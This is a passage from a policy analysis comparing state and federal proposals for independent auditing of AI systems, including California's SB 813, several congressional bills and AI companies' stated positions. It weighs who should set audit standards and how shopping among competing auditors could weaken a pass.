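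A larger weakness is that the developer writes its own framework. A company that promises to consider whether further tests are needed can comply more easily than one that promises to run them. The auditor can expose a broken promise, but a finding of "substantial compliance" alone doesn't show that the promises were demanding enough. To ensure that they were, the state would have to set minimum requirements for what developers promise or let the auditor judge whether the promises were adequate.

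### Federal proposals

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a federal proposal that would have had auditors make this further judgment. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft Great American AI Act in June 2026. A federal centre would license IVOs, and large frontier developers would have to hire one twice a year to check compliance and assess whether their safety frameworks and risk controls were adequate.

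The draft would also have restricted state laws on AI development for three years, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier AI safety but thought overriding state laws made it harmful on balance. Restricting state laws in exchange for federal oversight would be particularly unwise if federal auditors lacked a clear standard, because states could not enforce their own.

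Obernolte introduced the next version, the FRONTIER Act, in July, with Trahan as a cosponsor. Its requirements varied with a developer's size, and its uniform national rules were meant to prevent a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan later revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares her version with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act from two Democrats and a Republican in the House. None of the three would override stronger state laws, and none had become law by early December.

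| Proposal | Who writes the standard | Who checks | What a failure could lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | Developers write their frameworks; a federal centre writes voluntary standards | Licensed IVOs, twice a year | Referral to the Attorney General and possible civil penalties |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | A new regulator sets up evaluations, with no binding federal safety standard | IVOs | The government blocks a dangerous model |
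| MONITOR Act | A new regulator sets up evaluations for approving models | IVOs | The developer cannot release the model |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The government | Government evaluators inside companies | The Commerce Secretary blocks a release |

The proposals differ most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose an IVO cannot tell whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Under the MONITOR Act, the developer needs approval before release, so uncertainty would normally delay it. Under the revised FRONTIER Act, the government could block the release only if it decided the model was dangerous enough. The MONITOR Act is therefore more likely to hold back a safe model and less likely to let a dangerous one through.

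If the government can block models without a binding standard, a company might also learn how much risk the government will accept only after training a very expensive model. But the government would be free to act on dangers that the writers of a standard hadn't anticipated, and that freedom could be worth the uncertainty if an entirely new kind of attack appeared.

The SAFE AI Act is the clearest about who would set the standard. It gives that job to the government, which would still have to write the standard. The bill would also let officials limit how fast capabilities grow and require a specified level of human oversight. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, even if the models had passed a government test. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three bills, but they note that most of its measures would start only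 after 18 months, or in mid-2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power to stop a model would begin much sooner.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI support

Anthropic's position has become much firmer. In 2024, it said third-party testing would probably become a legal requirement, but that governments, companies and researchers needed to learn from early versions before deciding what standards to use. In June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing of models above a certain level of computing power. He wanted qualified third parties to assess the danger from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and AI-automated research, and the government to block or reverse the release of models that did not meet high safety standards.

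Amodei compared this system with aviation regulation, but aviation regulators have a numerical limit on catastrophic failures. "High standards" would need a comparable limit, or at least a list of dangerous capabilities and the safeguards required for each.

Anthropic's accompanying proposal gives evaluators access to its most capable models and an unredacted risk report. They would state in a published review whether they agreed with the company's main conclusions. The proposal also suggests government or pooled funding, which would make evaluators more financially independent than SB 813 would. A published disagreement would be valuable even without a pass mark, because a regulator or buyer could investigate the disputed point.

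OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI also backed the FRONTIER Act in September. The two companies and Google were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had suggested modelling one on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision.

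In a coalition letter, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups asked the Senate to ensure that the government, not AI companies, sets binding standards, and that independent audits are mandatory. The companies' support for outside testing doesn't settle who should set the standards, because a company can accept a strict auditor and still want a large say in what the auditor tests for.

### Whether a standard will follow

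Fathom's best argument for approving verifiers first is that nobody yet knows which rules would work. Andrew Freedman, its chief executive, said in a statement in Capitol Releases that lawmakers should not try to write perfect, permanent rules. He wants a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) gives this caution some support, noting that evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intend and that experts disagree about the key risks.

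The precedents Fathom cites are less helpful to its case. In the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), Fathom compares IVOs with the Financial Accounting Standards Board, NIST's cybersecurity frameworks and LEED, the green-building scheme. The accounting board writes rules that many competing auditors apply, and LEED publishes the points a building needs, so in both cases the people checking start from a common standard. NIST's frameworks are more flexible, but following one does not by itself show that a company has reached a particular level of safety.

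Competition without a common standard can also make a pass less informative. Suppose each IVO would pass 95% of careful companies and 30% of careless ones, and that half of all companies are careful. If the state assigned each company to one IVO, a company that passed would have a 76% chance of being careful. If companies could try up to five IVOs and show only a favourable report, nearly all careful companies would pass, but so would 83% of careless ones (1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>). A company with a pass would then have a 55% chance of being careful. This assumes that the IVOs' verdicts are independent; if they tended to agree, trying several would help careless companies less.

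Companies would not have to try all five if IVOs published different pass marks. A benefits company whose software wrongly flagged 4 in 100 valid claims could go straight to an IVO that allowed 5 in 100. The company could then truthfully advertise that a state-designated organisation had approved its software, and many buyers would not ask which limit it had met.

The White House's agreement with AI companies is an even clearer example of choosing auditors before setting standards. In December, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to write standards for their internal controls by the end of January. The agreement is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) reports that the "key areas" those controls must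 monitor are still not fully defined.

A month's gap is harmless if the auditors help write good standards before judging the companies against them, but it is a problem if a company can announce that it has hired an auditor and let people assume the auditor has found it safe. Desai (2026), who heads an assurance firm, also asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter qualifications, but nobody has a convincing answer to her question under this agreement.

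SB 813 could still lead to a standard because IVOs must send the agency and legislature yearly summaries of their methods. If the agency designates the first IVOs at the start of 2028, their summaries can't arrive before 2029. The law doesn't require the agency to compare the IVOs' verdicts or adopt the best method, so it postpones the choice of a standard indefinitely.

The agency could learn more by giving every IVO the same 20 systems to assess, with serious faults planted in 10 of them. An IVO that passed 6 of the faulty systems would have to explain why. If several IVOs caught all 10 but disagreed about the other 10, the agency could see whether they had used different measures or different limits. The agency could also require companies to disclose every IVO they hire, although that might take a change in the law. After a year or two, it would have a reasonable basis for adopting a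 common method for one use, such as benefits screening.

Postponing the standard does less damage under SB 813 than it would have under the 2025 draft, which would have given immunity to companies that satisfied a private certifier, because the signed law lets courts ignore a weak audit. California lawmakers now want independent auditors placed inside frontier AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). If the state makes these audits compulsory or lets them determine whether a model can be released, it will need to specify what the auditors must find.

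The benefits office does not have to wait for that. It can require an IVO audit in its contract, choose the IVO itself and specify the limit of 2 wrong flags in 100 for every group. The state's designation would help the office find a competent auditor, but the office would still be responsible for the limit.
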